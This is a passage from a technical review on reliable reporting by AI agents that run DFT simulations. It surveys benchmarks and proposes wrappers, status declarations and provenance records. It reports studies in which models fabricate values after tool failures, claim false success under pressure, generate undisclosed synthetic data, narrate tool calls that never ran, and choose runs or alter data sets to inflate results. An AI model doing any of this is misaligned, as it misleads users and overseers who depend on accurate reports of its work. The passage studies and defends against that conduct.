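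Other tests show that stronger warnings can make a model less likely to use correct tool results. With Llama 3.1 8B, Varlamov and colleagues found that asking the model to judge which source was more likely to be right made it defend correct answers 32 percentage points more often. But the model also followed correct tools 9 points less often and, after an explicit tool error, declined to answer 54 points less often. Telling it to withhold the answer and flag any disagreement reduced its use of correct tool results from 88% to 24%.

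Training had similar side effects. After training with one method, Mistral 7B kept its correct answers 41.8 percentage points more often but followed correct tools 27.6 points less often. The same method improved two other models without a detectable loss of this kind. Yang and colleagues found only small gains from training on search tasks, and some of those gains came with lower accuracy when the results were correct.

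Fixed rules for when to distrust a tool also have limits. Wang and Vemuri tested a rule that switched to a simple lookup of related papers' subjects when those subjects mostly agreed. It raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the group where the lookup worked best, but lowered it elsewhere and made the overall result slightly worse. By their best estimate, no rule using the four signals they examined could recover more than a third of the possible gain. Gathering new evidence is a more reliable way to settle a disagreement.

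### From disagreement to a second method

A workable procedure lets the model's expectation start a check but never replace the result:

1. **Record the expectation before the run.** The agent writes down a range or a direction and where it comes from. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar separation, in which the model answers first and compares in a second call, though they did not test it. Afterwards, the model may adjust its expectation to fit the output.
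2. **Compare in code.** A deterministic check flags any result outside the recorded range, so the flag doesn't depend on the model choosing to mention it.
3. **Go back through the cheap checks.** These cover the input file, convergence, the extracted quantity and its unit. A missing or unusable result needs separate treatment, because there is nothing to compare.
4. **Rerun or use a second method.** An identical rerun can reveal a damaged file or an unstable job. It can't reveal a wrong setting, because the program will make the same calculation again.
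5. **Report the disagreement.** The answer gives the result, the expectation, the extra check and its outcome. If the two methods differ by more than the claim allows, the agent reports no settled value.

The code-executor test illustrates the fourth step. Many agents made extra calls when the output was wrong. But the software altered every number in a problem by the same factor, so running the same code again returned the same wrong answer. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing the number 1. A simulation program can be checked in a similar way, by running a small case with a known answer.

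A second method can outweigh even a fairly reliable expectation. Take the second row of the first table, where the tool is right 80% of the time and the model 85%. Suppose a second method, also right 80% of the time and with independent errors, returns the same value as the first, and that two wrong results match one time in twenty. The possibilities in which the model disagrees are then:

- Both methods are right and the model is wrong: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.096
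- Both methods are wrong and the model is right: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0017
- All three are wrong: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0003

When the second method gives the same value, the chance that the value is right rises from 38% to 98% (0.096 / 0.098). The whole gain depends on the two methods being independent. If both programs read the same wrong structure, that shared error will make them agree on a wrong value.

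### What a model can expect from a DFT calculation

None of these experiments tested DFT, and the difference matters. A model can often work out a logarithm without a tool, so it has an answer to defend. It has no such answer for the total energy of a platinum slab, which depends on the pseudopotentials and other settings. What it can bring to the comparison is a set of bounds, trends and known limits:

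| Expectation | What a contradiction suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A relaxation ends at a lower energy than it started | A mixed-up file or a failed relaxation | A wrong unit |
| A higher plane-wave cutoff lowers the total energy or barely changes it | Another setting changed as well | An error common to all the runs |
| A CO molecule far above the slab has an adsorption energy near zero | Mismatched settings or too little vacuum | A wrong unit, since twice zero is still zero |
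| PBE favours the hollow by 0.10 to 0.24 eV, as in earlier publications | A reversed sign or a large error | Many errors of up to a factor of two |

How much the last check misses depends on the error. If the smaller errors from the code-executor test were applied to the correct platinum value of 0.1078 eV, the range would catch every reversed sign. It would miss every error that made the value larger, for the same reason that it misses a confusion of rydbergs with hartrees, and about 45% of those that made the value smaller. About 72% of the errors that kept the sign would produce no disagreement, so even a perfectly attentive agent would have no reason to start a second check.

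A remembered fact about a material can be a stronger reason to check a result. Cobalt monoxide is an insulator, so a model that knows this should question a metallic result. In Sotoudeh's run, the descent probe showed that the metallic state was false. The model could not have concluded this from its expectation alone, because some functionals wrongly predict that insulators are metals even when the calculation finds the lowest state. It would have had good reason to ask for the probe, but not to change "metal" to "insulator" in its report without it.

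The agent also has to establish what its second check covers. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that does not assess whether events are physically plausible in space, then cited the tool's result as proof that the timestamps were consistent. A DFT agent would make the same mistake if it cited the message that the self-consistency loop converged as evidence that the adsorption site was correct.

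On platinum, the model's expectation and the tool's result can disagree without either being wrong, since the expectation may come from the experiments and the result from PBE. The odds formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that both describe the same quantity. An agent that changed the sign of ΔE to match its expectation would be rejecting a correct result.

Xia and colleagues' calculation, run with a different agent and DFT program, supports the DREAMS result on the preferred site but not on the exact size of the preference, since the two values differ by 0.057 eV. PBE's prediction still disagrees with the experiments, and rerunning PBE cannot settle that disagreement. The agent could report: "PBE places CO in the fcc hollow, 0.108 eV lower in energy than on top. A published calculation with another program agrees on the site. Many low-temperature experiments find CO on top."

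## When the tool returns nothing usable and the model answers anyway

A simulation often gives the agent no usable result because the program never starts, the job crashes, or the energy field in the output is empty or garbled. The model should then report that no value is available, but language models sometimes state one anyway. In the platinum case, a model trained on the literature could write "0.15 eV" after a failed PBE run, and the number would look reasonable.

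### Failures with a success status

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 1,024 items to measure how often models answer anyway when a tool returns nothing usable. Each item asks for one exact value that only a tool can supply, such as the balance of a particular bank account. The test software forces the model to call the tool and returns the same unusable result however often the model retries.

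The items cover eight types of failure. Two of them, a server error and a timeout, return the status "error", while the other six return the status "ok" but no usable value.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the answers. Sethi and colleagues call an answer dishonest if it states a value without a warning, or if it declines to give one but invents a reason, such as a privacy policy. Repeating the tool's unusable output, such as giving "#Zx!!" as the balance, counts as stating a value, so the measure covers more than invented numbers. Calling an answer dishonest also doesn't mean that the model intended to deceive.

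The main analysis uses 688 of the items. In the other 336, the tool's description didn't cover the requested field, so a refusal that gave this reason was accurate, but the judge tended to mark it as false.

Under a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure, with 86 items of each:

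| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| A result without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

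The model did worst when the tool's output had something else where the value should have been. The overall rate of 14.1% depends on the mix of failures, and the average for the six silent types alone is 18.8%. The zeros are based on 172 items, so the true rate could still be one or two per cent. Models added a warning to an unusable value in only one of 5,111 responses.

The prompt affected the rate less than the status did. The rate was 10.2% without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, and it ranged from 12.1% to 24.7% under the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

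Sethi and colleagues mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran part of the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. All four models date from 2025 and were more than a year old when the paper appeared in September 2026. The smaller models had higher rates, so the most capable current ones may well do better. The evidence that the labels are accurate is also limited, because the judge comes from the same family as the main model and one person checked only 30 of its decisions.

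### Requiring the model to declare a status

Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write a line reading either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The instruction listed what counts as a failure, including empty results, placeholders and unreadable text. (The paper calls it a single sentence, though it runs to three.)

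The dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, or from 97 answers to six. Telling the model to check the tool's result, without giving it a way to declare failure, lowered the rate less, to 6.5% when that advice was added to the prompt and 4.5% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs to be allowed to do something other than answer. The status line also makes the model commit to a verdict before it writes the answer, which may account for part of the reduction.

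The instruction helped less in the frameworks' own prompts. It cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

Ordinary code can read the status line and act on it. At least 99.6% of the answers that declared a failure also reported it honestly in the text. Of the answers that left the line out, 46% to 49% contained a fabrication, so the software should treat a missing line as a failure. But the benchmark contained only failures, so it can't measure how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result.

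### Visible failures under pressure

The two zeros in the table suggest that a model reports a failure honestly once the tool signals it explicitly. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found an important exception. In each of its 100 tasks, the model sees a request and a record of what went wrong, such as a missing attachment, a crashed program or outdated data. One request in five is neutral. In the others, the user says they expect a particular answer, calls the matter urgent, forces a choice or asks the model to conceal the failure.

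Six models answered every request twice under each of three instructions, and human annotators scored all 3,600 responses. "False success" means claiming that an action or check succeeded when the record doesn't support it. "Fabricated detail" means stating something specific, such as a number or a quotation, that the model never received.

| Instruction | False success | Fabricated detail | Useful response |
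|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

These figures include results for much newer models than Sethi and colleagues tested. Under the first instruction, the false-success rate was 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. With the four required fields, it fell to 2.0% for Terra and zero for Sonnet 5.

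Breaking the results down by type of request makes them easier to reconcile with those of Sethi and colleagues. For the three models tested first, which include these two, false success reached 85.0% when the request forced a choice, but was close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent or named an expected answer. A visible error seems to be enough to prevent false success unless the user leaves no room for reporting it. But each type of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

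Both remedies give the model a place to state that it has no result. The four-field remedy changed several things at once, so Zhu and colleagues can't tell which changes mattered. Their benchmark, too, contains only failures, so a model that always reported a failure would have done well on it.

A question such as "Which site does CO prefer, on top or hollow?" forces a choice between two answers. If a job has failed, the results support neither answer, so the request or the answer form should include "not determined" as a third option.

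An agent that can write and run code may also generate data to replace what is missing. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In three of the 33 tasks, the data were missing. The paper reports that every model generated synthetic data in all three, although it scored only 17 of those 21 runs as faulty.

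In one of these tasks, the file of sensor readings contained column headings but no data. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3 °C and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that didn't exist.

When the prompt no longer explicitly pressured the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models generated synthetic data just as often, but disclosed it more often.

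This kind of fabrication is harder to catch because it produces a tool result. If an agent runs a script that only prints "−1469.97290 Ry", the record will contain that energy even though no DFT calculation took place. A checker therefore has to confirm that the simulation program produced the number, not just that some tool returned it.

### Calls that never ran

In other cases the model describes a tool's result although no tool ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) looked for this in 13 models that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. It found such reports in no runs by GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% of runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% of runs by Hermes 3, a small open model. The true rates are probably higher, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

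The surrounding software caused much of the problem. The model wrote each tool call as plain text and was supposed to wait for the result, but nothing stopped it from going straight on to a final answer that used a predicted result. The software checked for a final answer first, so it ended the episode before the tool ran. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran, the model had written the call and the answer together.

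The software used to run a model can change how often it calls a tool. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% through an interface that handles tool calls separately from the text. Gurram suggests using such an interface, stopping the model's output after each call, or rejecting any final answer given after a call that has not run.

Scoring only the final answers hid the problem. On 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when graded by matching words from a reference text, but only 5.6% when code checked which calls had run and what values they returned, because it had used no tool in 94% of those runs. Human annotators also accepted some plausible answers from runs without a tool call, because their reference described the task but didn't give the correct values.

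The rates are weak evidence about current models, because most of the 13 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. On another set of tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones, so the use of simulated tools does not alone explain the rates.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, covers prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a tool call and a made-up result, as if a database had returned it.

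That is a large improvement, but the developer measured it itself, and the test covered missing tools, not failed ones. A gain on one test may not carry over to another. Anthropic's system card describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved on hallucination over Sonnet 4.6, but when Zhu and colleagues tested six models without special instructions, Sonnet 5 had the highest false-success rate.

A DFT agent can have the same problem when it submits jobs to a cluster and writes its report before they finish. The harness can prevent this by accepting a final answer only if the cluster's job scheduler shows that every calculation the answer relies on has finished.

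### Turning silent DFT failures into errors

DFT programs produce many silent failures. For example, a Quantum ESPRESSO run can end with "JOB DONE" even though it has not converged. Quantum ESPRESSO is also written in Fortran, and Fortran programs print a row of asterisks when a number is too wide for its column. The asterisks resemble the placeholders that misled Gemini 2.5 Flash most often.

A truncated file may be more dangerous in DFT than in the benchmark, where the requested value was visibly missing. If the cluster stops a relaxation at its time limit, the file already contains converged energies for earlier positions of the atoms, each flagged with an exclamation mark. A stale file left by an earlier run can even be complete and correct, but for a different input.

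Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent failures into declared ones before the model sees them, though they did not test this. For a DFT program, a wrapper can do the conversion. A wrapper is a piece of ordinary code that starts the program, inspects what it leaves behind and only then passes a result to the model. It should carry out these checks in order and stop at the first failure:

| Problem | How the wrapper detects it | Error code |
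|---|---|---|
| The job never started or crashed | The scheduler has no record of the job, or lists it as failed | RUN_FAILED |
| The output belongs to another run | The file is older than the job, or the input's fingerprint doesn't match | STALE_OUTPUT |
| The output is incomplete | The program's closing line is missing | TRUNCATED |
| The loop did not reach self-consistency | The last loop has no convergence message | SCF_NOT_CONVERGED |
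| The relaxation did not finish | The largest force exceeds the tolerance | RELAX_NOT_CONVERGED |
| The value is unusable | The energy is missing, is not a finite number or has no unit | NO_VALUE |

The stale-file check comes early because an old file from a successful run would pass every later check. Giving each run its own directory keeps files from being overwritten and also prevents most stale-file errors.

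If every check passes, the wrapper returns the value with its unit and source. Otherwise it returns a message like this:

```
{
  "status": "error",
  "code": "SCF_NOT_CONVERGED",
  "run": "pt111_top_03",
  "message": "Loop stopped after 200 rounds. No energy available."
}
```

The message deliberately contains no energy value. If it included the last value printed, the model might pass it on, as the models in the benchmark passed on garbled values. An agent that repairs failed runs needs the unconverged energies, which a separate diagnostic tool can supply. The tool that calculates final results should have no access to that output.

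Errors also have to carry through to later steps. Suppose the on-top calculation on platinum stops before self-consistency, and its last printed energy is 0.05 eV too high. Subtracting the hollow energy then gives 0.158 eV instead of 0.108 eV. The wrong value is well inside the published range for PBE, so the code that does the subtraction should return an error if either input has one. It should never replace a missing energy with zero, because two missing energies would then give a difference of zero, which would look like no preference between the sites.

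The wrapper works best together with a declared status. The model states whether it obtained a result, and the harness compares that line with the wrapper's own status. If the model declares "OK" after the wrapper returned an error, the harness withholds the answer. (Checking each number in the text against the recorded results is a further step.)

The wrapper catches only the problems on its list. A run that settles on a false self-consistent state, like those in Sotoudeh's census of magnetic oxides, passes every check. The tolerances also have to suit the task, since a force limit stricter than the question requires would make the wrapper report useful results as errors.

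### Running several times and reporting the best

A report can mislead even when every value in it comes from a successful run. If an agent runs a calculation many times and shows only the most favourable result, the reader can't tell how much of the success was luck. Suppose a flawed workflow has a 20% chance of landing close to a published value by accident. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one does so is

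1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

With ten attempts it is 89%.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for this habit. Both systems carry out whole machine-learning projects, from the plan to the written paper. Machine-learning researchers fit a method to training data, compare versions on validation data and keep a test set for one final measurement. Choosing a version by its test score defeats that purpose, because the best score will partly reflect chance.

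For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They asked each system to pick the best, ten times per project. They then repeated the exercise with the test scores reversed, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made about the same choices both times.

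| Attempt the system picked | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | AI Scientist v2: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let test scores influence which attempt they selected, because their developers built the selection step so that it can see the test results. The influence was much stronger in The AI Scientist v2. The study found no evidence that either system picked whichever measure of success made its results look best, and none of the seven models in *SciIntegrity-Bench* did so in the tasks designed to tempt them. It therefore makes sense to inspect the software's selection rule before looking for selective wording in the report.

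Luo and colleagues also found undisclosed changes to the data. Each system worked on 20 data sets in which some labels were deliberately wrong, so the expected accuracy of an honest method was at most 70% or 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.48% in a fourth. In those four runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. The finished papers did not always mention these changes.

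Press reports have put this more strongly. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which covers a talk by Shah, says that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The preprint documents substituted and reduced data sets that the papers did not disclose, which is a serious problem but a narrower one than fabricating results. Samuel Schmidgall, a co-developer of Agent Laboratory, told Science that the core findings were worth taking seriously.

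The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models may not solve the problem. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) tested 18 model variants on 36 tasks covering many forms of misconduct. Neither larger models nor those that reason at length were reliably better.

Selective reporting is hard to detect from the finished text. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for it in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model caught 32% of the cases from the paper alone. It caught 67% when it also had the logs and code, but it then wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects.

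In DFT, choosing among several runs is often correct. For each site on platinum, the agent should run all the orientations of the molecule and keep the lowest energy. It should do the same for the possible arrangements of magnetic moments in an oxide. This rule comes from physics, since the stable state is the one with the lowest energy, but the energies are comparable only if all the runs use the same settings and have converged.

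It is wrong to choose a run because its answer looks right. Suppose an agent calculates ΔE for slabs of three, four, five and six layers and reports only the slab whose value is closest to the literature. The agreement with the literature is then very weak evidence that the result is correct, and the report leaves out the spread between the slabs, which would have shown how uncertain the result is.

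To prevent this, the agent should record its selection rule before the first run, without referring to the expected answer. The harness should then add a complete list of runs to the report, taken from the scheduler's log rather than the agent's memory. The list gives each run's settings and outcome and, if the agent left the run out, the reason. A reader who sees "one of four slab thicknesses, chosen by the convergence rule" can judge the result fairly and ask for the other three values.

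## Tying every reported number to a recorded tool result

A run can pass every check described so far, and the number in the model's answer can still differ from the one the program returned. A provenance record, which links each value to the call, inputs and earlier results that produced it, can be used to catch this error. The model has to cite the record for each number in its answer, and ordinary code then compares that number with the recorded value.

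### The design as an algorithm

1. Only a tool call can create a record. The model can read the store but can't write to it.
2. Each record has an identifier and holds the tool's name, its arguments, the value, the unit and the identifiers of the records it came from, called its parents.
3. Before the first run, the user or a planning agent names the results that the report must contain, so the agent can't quietly drop an inconvenient one.
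4. A tool does all the arithmetic. It takes identifiers instead of typed numbers, and its output becomes a new record.
5. The model attaches an identifier to every result it reports.
6. Code checks the draft before the user sees it:

```
for each required result:
    if the draft does not cite it: reject
for each reported number:
    if it has no identifier: reject
    if no record has that identifier: reject
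    if the value or unit does not match: reject
```

If the arithmetic tool accepts numbers the model types in, the model can invent 0.15, multiply it by one and get a genuine record for 0.15. A script that only prints an energy would also get a genuine record, so only the wrapper around the simulation program should create records of simulated energies.

### Tracing one number back

Suppose a report states that CO is 0.108 eV lower in energy in the hollow site with PBE, and cites record R5. The table uses made-up identifiers and the round total energies from earlier sections.

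| Record | Tool | Value | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Cutoff convergence test | 95 Ry | The test runs |
| R2 | Relaxation with CO on top | −1469.96498 Ry | R1 |
| R3 | Relaxation with CO in the hollow | −1469.97290 Ry | R1 |
| R4 | Subtraction, R2 − R3 | 0.00792 Ry | R2, R3 |
| R5 | Conversion to electronvolts | 0.1078 eV | R4 |

A checker who traces R5 back through its parents sees one conversion, from rydbergs, and a subtraction in the right order. Both total energies also have R1 as a parent, so the two runs used the same cutoff. If R3 instead pointed to an earlier test that gave a cutoff of 80 rydbergs, the comparison would be invalid, and the checker could see this without opening an input file.

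Code can also follow the links forward from a changed value and mark every result that depends on it as stale. For example, once DREAMS had raised its provisional cutoff, every result that depended on the old value was out of date. Comparing a reported number with its record can't reveal this, because the old record still exists and still matches.

A lattice constant takes more steps to trace, since it usually comes from a fit to the energies of several cells of different sizes. Each energy is an input to the fit and was calculated with its own settings and structure.

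Such records are much older than language-model agents. AiiDA, a workflow manager for materials simulations, stores calculations and their data as a linked graph. W3C PROV, the general standard for describing such histories, dates from 2013. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that these records show what a system ran, but not which evidence supports a given claim in its report. The identifiers in the draft connect claims to their evidence.

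The history can also break off before it reaches the reported number. *Ontology-based knowledge graph infrastructure for interoperable atomistic simulation data* (2026) gives the example of the vacancy formation energy, the energy it takes to remove one atom from a crystal. For a crystal model with 32 atoms, the formula is

E_vac = E(31 atoms) − (31/32) × E(32 atoms)

People often do the scaling and subtraction by hand, in a script or notebook that leaves no structured record. The published value then has no recorded history, even though the two total energies used to calculate it have a full one.

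An outside reader also needs access to the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing and machine learning. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### How DREAMS builds the chain

The DREAMS developers give the most detailed description of such a design for DFT on the University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* page. They say this part of the system is still in development and is not in the published paper. The page is therefore better evidence of how to build the chain than of how well it works.

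The developers started from five failures that kept recurring in an early version:

| Failure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| The agent invented a final result | Every number in the report must cite a stored result |
| It invented a value for a later step to use | Important settings must cite the result they came from |
| It worked out a number itself | Guarded tools do the arithmetic |
| It reported success after a tool had reported failure | Code compares the report with the stored result |
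| It reused a result that was no longer valid | Parent links show what each result depends on |

In DREAMS, every tool call must include a reason for each setting and briefly state which study the call belongs to. For a cutoff of 95 rydbergs, the agent would have to state whether it is varying the cutoff in a test or took the value from a finished test. The tools reject calls without these fields, so the requirement doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

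When the tool finishes, the software stores a record, which DREAMS calls an artifact, containing the value, the arguments, the stated reasons and the identifiers of its parents. A person can mark settings as sensitive because they affect the answer. The agent must cite an earlier artifact for each sensitive setting, and code checks that the artifact exists and holds the same value.

When a number comes from a raw output file, the agent must also supply the passage that contains it, and the extraction tool checks the value against that passage. This prevents the agent from rounding or adjusting the number before storing it.

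As the developers say, the agent can't invent a reference that passes both the existence check and the value check, but it can still cite a real artifact that has the right value and the wrong meaning. In one kind of error they describe, the agent supports a k-point setting by citing the result of a cutoff test. DREAMS leaves such cases to a separate judge model.

### Fabrication with and without a tool layer

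In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) measured what happens when a similar rule governs a whole set of tools. PEN-STACK serves agents that plan genome writing, the insertion of whole genes at chosen places in human DNA. Each tool returns a fixed data structure that holds the value, its source and the limits within which the tool applies. If a question falls outside those limits, the tool returns a "known-unknown" instead of a number.

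The test had 40 planning goals, and each required six quantities that a model can't work out for itself, such as a safety score for the chosen site. Ali and colleagues counted a quantity as fabricated if the model stated it as fact and no tool call had produced it. The first three columns of figures show the share of the 240 quantities that each model fabricated. The last column shows the share that it resolved through a tool call, either with a number or a known-unknown.

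| Model | No tools, ordinary prompt | No tools, told not to fabricate | With tools | Resolved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion parameters) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% |

When the three models had access to the tools, an audit checked every number they reported against a direct call to the same tool and found no mismatches on any of the 40 goals. The smallest model fabricated nothing, but it resolved only about a quarter of the required quantities.

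The near-total fabrication in the first column occurred under an ordinary prompt that told the models to fill in all six fields. This resembles the forced-choice requests that produced most of the false claims of success in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Telling the models not to fabricate removed almost all of the fabrication, so the argument for the tool layer is narrower than the first column suggests. However, zero cases in 240 are still compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%, and nobody can know in advance how well an instruction will work on another model. The tools can also supply some of the values, which a model that has only learned to decline can't do.

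Ali and colleagues also tested the rule with the language model switched off. The code passed all eight goals in a separate set. In 14 probes of whether claims had sources, every claim had a citation and no unsupported claim was accepted. This is evidence that the code provides the protection and would still do so with a less careful model. But the sets are small, the developers wrote them, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time.

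PEN-STACK locks each result after a tool returns it, so a later step can't alter it by ordinary means. However, a program that imports the library can still bypass the lock or create a result without running a tool, and results sent over the web interface arrive as ordinary editable data. Ali and colleagues advise against running the library in the same environment as an agent that can execute code. A DFT agent usually can execute code, so the store should run as a separate service that accepts records only from the approved tools.

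### A guard that looks for patterns

A simpler guard only checks for signs that the model has answered without a tool. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes one built for an agent that advises engineers on printing metal parts with a laser. The agent's tools use the laser's power and speed to predict the size of the molten metal pool, the amount of spatter (droplets that fly out of the pool) and the likely defects.

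If no tool has returned a usable result since the user's last message, the guard blocks any answer that contains a tool call written out as text, or a value in the units that the tools use for spatter and melt-pool size. To test it, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 145 prompts, five times each, with the normal instructions but no tools. The guard blocked 620 of the 755 answers. In the normal runs, 29 answers had a good reason not to use a tool, and the guard blocked none of them.

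Most of those 620 answers were easy to recognise, and 612 contained a made-up tool call. In 63% of the runs, the model stopped after writing the call, so an engineer would see stray code and no prediction. In 17.5%, the model went on to invent a result.

The guard did much worse under a neutral prompt that gave the model only its role. The model no longer wrote fake tool calls, but in 90% of the 505 runs where it was asked for predictions or settings, it still gave numbers, verdicts or recommended settings. It never disclosed that it had no predictive model to consult. The guard blocked only 12% of all answers under this prompt.

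Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added rules against stating any outcome value or recommending any setting unless the answer disclosed that no model was available. With these rules, the guard caught 62% of the answers that lacked this disclosure, up from 14%.

When explicitly instructed to admit that no model was available, 80% of the answers did so, though most answers still offered estimates. Another 16% gave a substantive answer without this admission, and even the expanded guard caught only 11% of these. Most judged the requested settings but gave no number. A rule against such judgments would have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers.

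The guard also never compares a reported number with a recorded tool result. Once a tool has returned a usable result, the guard lets any answer through. This rarely mattered in the runs with tools, because all 385 reported spatter values that could be scored matched the tool's output to within 1%.

The agent did invent parameter ranges, though. When a user asked for a laser power or speed outside a tool's range, the tool moved the value to the nearest limit and returned the value it had used, but not the full range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the agent made up a range, such as 160 to 240 watts when the real one was 160 to 430. After the developers added the range to the tool's output, the agent reported it correctly in all 50 repeated runs. Strict value matching would have rejected the invented limit of 240 watts because no record contained it, but if the tool returns the facts that a user is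 likely to ask about, the agent doesn't need to guess.

### Matching values and matching text

A strict value check needs a rule for rounding, or it will reject "0.108 eV" because the record holds 0.1078. A sensible rule accepts the reported value v if the recorded value u rounds to it at the number of decimals shown, d:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Here "0.11 eV" passes, since it differs from the record by 0.0022 and the limit is 0.005. "0.12 eV" fails.

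Small changes to this rule can make it much weaker. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the display software marks a number as verified only if the model has tagged it with a source and its value matches the source. All other numbers stay unmarked, and the model can't forge the mark by writing a tick. One permitted rule rounds both numbers to a fixed number of decimals before comparing them. With one decimal, a reported 0.1499 eV would match a recorded 0.1078 eV, because both round to 0.1, although the reported value is 39% too high. The comparison should therefore use the precision of the number the model printed.

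A looser approach compares text. *TRACER* (2026) describes a system for agents that use tools such as image description and web search. Its prompt requires every sentence to cite a passage that appears character for character in a tool's output. The model also labels how the sentence relates to the passage, such as quotation, summary or inference. This approach covers sentences without numbers, but finding the cited passage in the output doesn't show that the sentence follows from it.

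| Statement | Matching the value in a cited record | Matching a quoted passage |
|---|---|---|
| "0.108 eV" | Passes with the rounding rule | A search for "0.108" fails if the output has "0.1078" |
| "10.4 kJ/mol" | Passes if a tool made the conversion | Needs the "inference" label, and nobody checks the arithmetic |
| "0.2156 eV", after a mistake with the units | Fails, because no approved conversion produced it | Can pass as an inference from the two total energies |
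| "CO prefers the hollow" | Needs a separate rule, such as ΔE > 0 | Can cite ΔE, but code can't judge the conclusion |

Rules can check qualitative claims whose wording has a definite meaning. Code can test "prefers the hollow" by the sign of ΔE, but it can test "strongly prefers" only if somebody sets a threshold first. A reader has to check other conclusions, such as an explanation of why CO binds there.

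Automatic matching can also reject sound answers. Crystalyse, an agent for designing inorganic crystals, has a "render gate" that blocks material properties that lack a tool source. Nduma, Park and Walsh (2025), in *Crystalyse*, tested the gate on eight scenarios, and it raised eight flags, all of them false alarms. The causes were a zero written as "+0", truncated text, and numbers in chemical formulas that the gate misclassified as properties. The gate handled 18 derived values without a problem. Because the answers contained no fabricated properties, the test does not show how many fabrications the gate would catch.

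The model can avoid some of these errors by writing a placeholder such as "{R5}" instead of the number. The harness can then insert the value and unit from the record, rounded by a fixed rule. Code has to look for stray numbers only in the rest of the text, where the exceptions are easier to list: formulas, dates, and figures from the literature, which need their own source.

### A real value cited for the wrong purpose

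Suppose the report contains the sentence "With LDA, the hollow is lower by 0.1078 eV" and cites R5. That record exists, and its value and unit match, but it holds the PBE result, which is about a third of the LDA value.

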